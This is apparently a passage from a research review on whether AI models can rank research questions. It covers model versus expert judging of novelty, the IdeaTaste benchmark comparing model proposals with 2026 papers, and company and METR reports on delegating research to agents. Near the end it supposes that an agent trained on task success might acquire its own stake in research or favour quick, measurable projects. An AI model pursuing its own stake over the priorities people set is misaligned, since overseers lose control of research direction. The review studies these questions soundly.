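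When the judges saw the questions side by side, Gemini scored at least one of GPT-5.5's five questions as less obvious than the authors' question 79 percent of the time. That is slightly below the five in six, or 83 percent, expected if all six questions were equally good and there were no ties, because GPT-5.5 had five questions in each comparison and the authors had one.

The comparison with experts is more informative. Two of them compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which, for 50 sets of papers:

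| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts tended to prefer the authors' questions, while the models tended to prefer GPT-5.5's. A preference for machine-written prose probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also worded the authors' reconstructed questions. Gemini even preferred GPT-5.5's questions to the ones it had worded, which fits Żatuchin's finding that models don't particularly favour their own text.

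Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that model judges of novelty are unreliable, partly because the experts agreed with each other 60 percent of the time and with the models only 22 to 40 percent. But two people choosing at random, while preferring each side as often as these experts did, would agree on about 49 percent of the sets, so the experts agreed only slightly more than chance about which particular questions were better. The study gives good evidence that models and experts tend to prefer opposite sides, but much weaker evidence that the experts shared a standard the models failed to apply.

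The experts explained their preference by saying that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and too closely tied to the papers it had read. When the researchers asked Gemini to score this fault from 0 to 3, where higher means narrower, GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35 and the authors' questions averaged 0.47. Gemini had preferred GPT-5.5's questions for novelty, but it could detect this fault when asked to. A funder who cares about breadth would do better to ask a model to judge it directly than to assume that its judgments of novelty account for it.

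## What research systems in use choose, and what people still choose

Most of the tests so far gave a model a short list of options and asked it to choose. A research system in use also has to decide what to propose. Researchers have compared what models propose with what scientists later publish, and the companies that build the models have begun to report how much of their own research they delegate to them.

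### Proposing research from the literature of 2025

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only papers published by the end of 2025. For each proposal, a model had up to 20 steps to search those papers, plan and write. The researchers then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers published from January to August 2026 in four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations that a program can use for planning) and automated research.

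Their first measure compares reading lists. Suppose a proposal cites 10 papers, a human paper cites 20, and five papers are on both lists. Together they cite 25 different papers, so the overlap is 5/25, or 0.2. Zhong and colleagues find the closest human paper for each proposal and average these overlaps to get a. They also find the closest proposal for each human paper and average those overlaps to get b. The score combines the two averages:

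citation matching = 2ab / (a + b)

If every proposal copied the reading list of the same human paper, a would be 1, but b would be tiny because the proposals would miss most of what other people read. With b at 0.02, the score would be about 0.04.

The second measure compares ideas. A language model summarises each abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, a search program finds the five most similar proposals, and another language model judges whether any of them agrees with the paper under each heading. Agreement counts for more under headings where it is rare. Each heading has a weight of −log<sub>2</sub> p, where p is the fraction of the 2026 papers that agree with another 2026 paper under that heading. Three people checked 40 pairs of summaries, and the model's judgements matched the majority view 87.5 percent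 of the time on problems and 70 percent on motivations.

By both measures, the 2026 papers resemble each other far more than the proposals resemble them. On average, the proposals scored about 26 percent as high as the papers did on citations and 18 percent as high on ideas. Newer models did no better. On ideas, the two models trained before 2026 reached about 26 percent, while the four released in 2026, which may have seen some of the papers during training, reached 14 percent.

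The comparison favours the papers in some ways. People writing in the summer of 2026 knew about that year's earlier discoveries, and one research group may publish two papers with nearly the same reading list. There were also many more papers than the 300 proposals in a typical set, so each paper had more chances to match another. But when Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, the proposals' scores rose only gradually and levelled off well below the papers' scores.

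### Problems and approaches

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the directions a community works on more readily than its approaches. This would help a system that ranks questions, which has to judge what is worth asking but not how to answer it. One of their examples concerns language models made of many specialised parts, called experts, which slow down when they have to fetch an expert from storage. A 2026 paper retrained the component that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One proposal addressed the same problem by predicting which experts the model would need next, without changing the model. IdeaTaste counts these as different approaches, but someone ranking questions would see only the question of how to reduce the delay.

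The figures for particular problems are less encouraging. The table covers machine learning systems and comes from the version of the experiment where models chose their own topics.

| Part of the idea | Weight | 2026 papers matching another paper | Matching a proposal by Llama 4 Scout | Matching a proposal by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 1.8 | 28.3% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Motivation | 1.2 | 42.6% | 17.6% | 1.1% |
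| Approach | 4.6 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 3.8 | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Multiplying each share by its weight shows that problems and motivations contribute about two-thirds of the papers' own score in this area. A model that matched people on those two parts, but never on an approach or a plan, would have reached about two-thirds of the human level, yet no set of proposals reached half. So the models' trouble with approaches can't explain the whole gap, and they also differed from people over which problems to work on.

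The more favourable finding about directions is based on broader labels. The 2026 papers on automated research covered 200 kinds of task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote as many proposals as there were papers, but covered only 36 kinds when it could choose freely. It covered 125 when Zhong and colleagues assigned it a topic for each proposal, and 192 when it could also read earlier proposals. The researchers had drawn the topics from the older literature in proportion to how common each was, so people's past choices produced much of the extra variety.

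Covering only 36 kinds of task may not be a fault. A model that answers the same request more than a thousand times is more like one scientist than a community, and it would be odd for a scientist to name a different question as the most important in her field every morning. Scientists in a community work on different questions because they have different skills and equipment, and because they gain little by duplicating each other's work. A system asked only for the top question should give the same answer each time. To test whether it ranks well, researchers would have to ask it to put many questions in order, which IdeaTaste doesn't do.

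### Resemblance and merit

Published papers show what a community chose to study, and it may have chosen badly. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, writing that low matching does not by itself imply low quality. IdeaTaste therefore tests how well a model predicts verdicts, and a model could score well by reproducing a neglect like the one Reiss and Kitcher found in malaria research.

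To assess the proposals' quality, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven experienced reviewers to score 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The next table shows these scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, alongside the idea-matching scores averaged over the four areas.

| Source | Idea matching | Contribution | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 17.7 | 22.5 |
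| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 45.8 | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 41.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 52.1 | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 51.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 63.5 | 46.9 |
| 2026 papers | 12.3% | 54.0 | 49.5 |

The models that matched human ideas least often tended to get the best reviews. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the fewest, and reviewers rated its contribution above that of the published papers. Llama 4 Scout may match more papers because its proposals are vague and the judge is instructed to ignore differences in the level of detail. The figures are rough because reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model. The matching scores also come from the setting where models could read earlier proposals, while the reviewed proposals came from the other settings. Still, these results don't support using resemblance to published work as a measure of merit.

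A proposal that matches no human paper could be a weak idea or a good one that everyone has overlooked. To find out which is more common, Zhong and colleagues made sure that half of the reviewed proposals matched a 2026 paper at least on the problem and half had no match.

| Score | Matched proposals | Unmatched proposals | Matched papers | Unmatched papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 45.5 | 45.1 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
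| Feasibility | 66.2 | 61.5 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| Expected success | 54.2 | 46.6 | 69.0 | 72.4 |
| Overall rating | 39.2 | 37.9 | 50.0 | 49.0 |

They infer that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. The scores support only the narrower conclusion that reviewers thought the unmatched proposals less likely to work. Reviewers rated the contribution of matched and unmatched proposals almost the same, and contribution is the closest of these scores to significance. With only 48 proposals in each group, even the difference in expected success could be partly due to chance.

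The larger gap between proposals and papers is also hard to interpret. Reviewers thought 86 percent of the proposals were machine-written, and some may have scored them lower for that reason. Reviewers also read each document's abstract, and a published paper's abstract usually reports that the method worked.

The chance of success still matters when ranking questions. Suppose answering question A would be worth 20 and answering question B would be worth 5. If the best available approach to A has a 10 percent chance of working and the best approach to B has an 80 percent chance, funding A is worth 2 on average and funding B is worth 4. A system that estimated A's value correctly but badly overestimated its chance of success would rank A first. So a model that is poor at finding workable approaches may also rank questions poorly, even if somebody else does the research. Reiss and Kitcher avoided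 this difficulty by applying their fair-share principle to diseases that are about equally tractable.

### Who chooses the questions at AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research agents were doing 3.1 working days of labour for every one done by people. But according to the announcement, "people still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

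OpenAI's evidence that people still choose what to research comes partly from sorting its agents' text by kind of work. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of that text. This is weak evidence, because a decision takes few words. If an agent wrote 50 words recommending a project and 100,000 words of code to carry it out, planning would be about 0.05 percent of its output, even if everybody followed the recommendation. A more useful measure would be how often researchers study something because an agent suggested it.

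The company's figures on human help are more informative. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents already had a question to work on, yet often still needed steering. Some interventions may have been trivial, though, so the figure doesn't measure how often a person had to correct the agent's judgment about what mattered.

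Anthropic announced in the same month that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. At level 3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt. A person still writes the prompt and supervises the work, so the 26 percent figure does not mean that Claude chose a quarter of the projects. The system would identify the problem itself only at level 5, where it would also develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic found no work at that level.

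A scale like this could easily miss a system that ranks research questions. If a program chose every question at a laboratory and people did all the other work, none of the work would reach level 5, and the laboratory would look barely automated. So models could have a good deal of influence over what people study even if no work reaches level 5.

Another of Anthropic's figures could be misread in a similar way. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work. For research done by AI itself, the share was 12 percent. The higher share doesn't necessarily mean that Claude gives safety a higher priority than the staff do, since people may have assigned the agents more safety work, perhaps because it was easier to delegate. To learn about the agents'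 own priorities, Anthropic would have to give them a computing budget and let them divide it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) distinguishes carrying out an assigned task from deciding which problems are worth working on. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps growing while people keep control of the direction.

Some experiments fall between the two. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a study from April 2026 in which Anthropic gave nine agents a research problem and let them choose the hypotheses and experiments. Choosing which hypothesis to test first is a small-scale way of ranking research questions. But a hypothesis in such a study matters only because it might help with the assigned problem, much as the question about syphilis and climate mattered only as a clue to a cause. In terms of Kitcher's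 significance graph, the agents could judge how a hypothesis bore on the problem without having to decide which problem was worth solving.

Branwen expects competition to push people out of the process, and as agents get faster, this could extend even to the larger choices. Suppose a team spends 10 days choosing a project and 90 days carrying it out. If agents make the second part ten times faster, the whole project takes 19 days, and more than half of that time goes to choosing. A company in a hurry could then save a lot of time by letting a model draw up the list of projects. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and The Next Web reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

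### An outside look at Anthropic

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined some of these claims in an eleven-week review of Anthropic's internal research, and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because researchers used AI as an assistant. Human researchers remained in control, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions and noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

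This is better evidence than a company's description of itself, but readers can't check much of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying they protected commercial information and avoided giving other developers a roadmap. The estimate of a doubled pace also comes from an index of tasks whose results are easy to verify. It's hard to verify that a research question is a good one, so models could improve quickly on the index without getting any better at choosing questions.

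Staff surveys don't show who chose the research topics either. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, citing its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

The companies also have reasons to want particular answers. During METR's review, Anthropic was preparing to go public. Investors may like to hear that models do much of the work, while regulators and the public may prefer to hear that people are in charge. Both can be true, but outsiders have little way to tell how much a model's suggestions influenced the people who made the final decision.

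### Agents as evidence about a ranker without goals

Even perfect records from these companies wouldn't show whether a ranker needs interests of its own. People may keep control of priorities because they are responsible for the results, don't trust the models, or enjoy choosing, so the fact that they still choose doesn't show that a model would choose badly.

The systems are also a poor test of the question because developers train them as agents that complete tasks, often by rewarding success. If such an agent chose excellent questions, it might have done so because it had acquired a stake in the research, or only because it knew a lot about science and people. If it chose badly, its training might have taught it to favour projects with quick, measurable results. Either way, its choices would not show how well a non-agentic system such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would do. The same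 problem affects IdeaTaste, whose models worked as agents when they searched the literature and wrote their proposals.

A more direct experiment would train one copy of a model to complete research projects and another only to make accurate predictions. Both would then rank the same list of questions, using the same documents and the same account of what a group of people need and want to know. People from that group could judge the rankings, with time to study the questions and without knowing which copy had produced which ranking. If the second copy did as well as the first, training a system to pursue outcomes would not have improved its ranking. If the second did worse, the developers would still have to check whether the first did better because it had a stake in the outcomes or because it had learned how projects fail.

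Nobody seems to have run this experiment. The companies could begin with a cheaper one, because they know which projects their researchers considered and dropped. They could ask both kinds of system to rank the dropped projects alongside the ones that went ahead, then fund a few of the dropped projects that the systems ranked high. Without that last step, the comparison would only measure agreement with the researchers, since dropped projects have no results.
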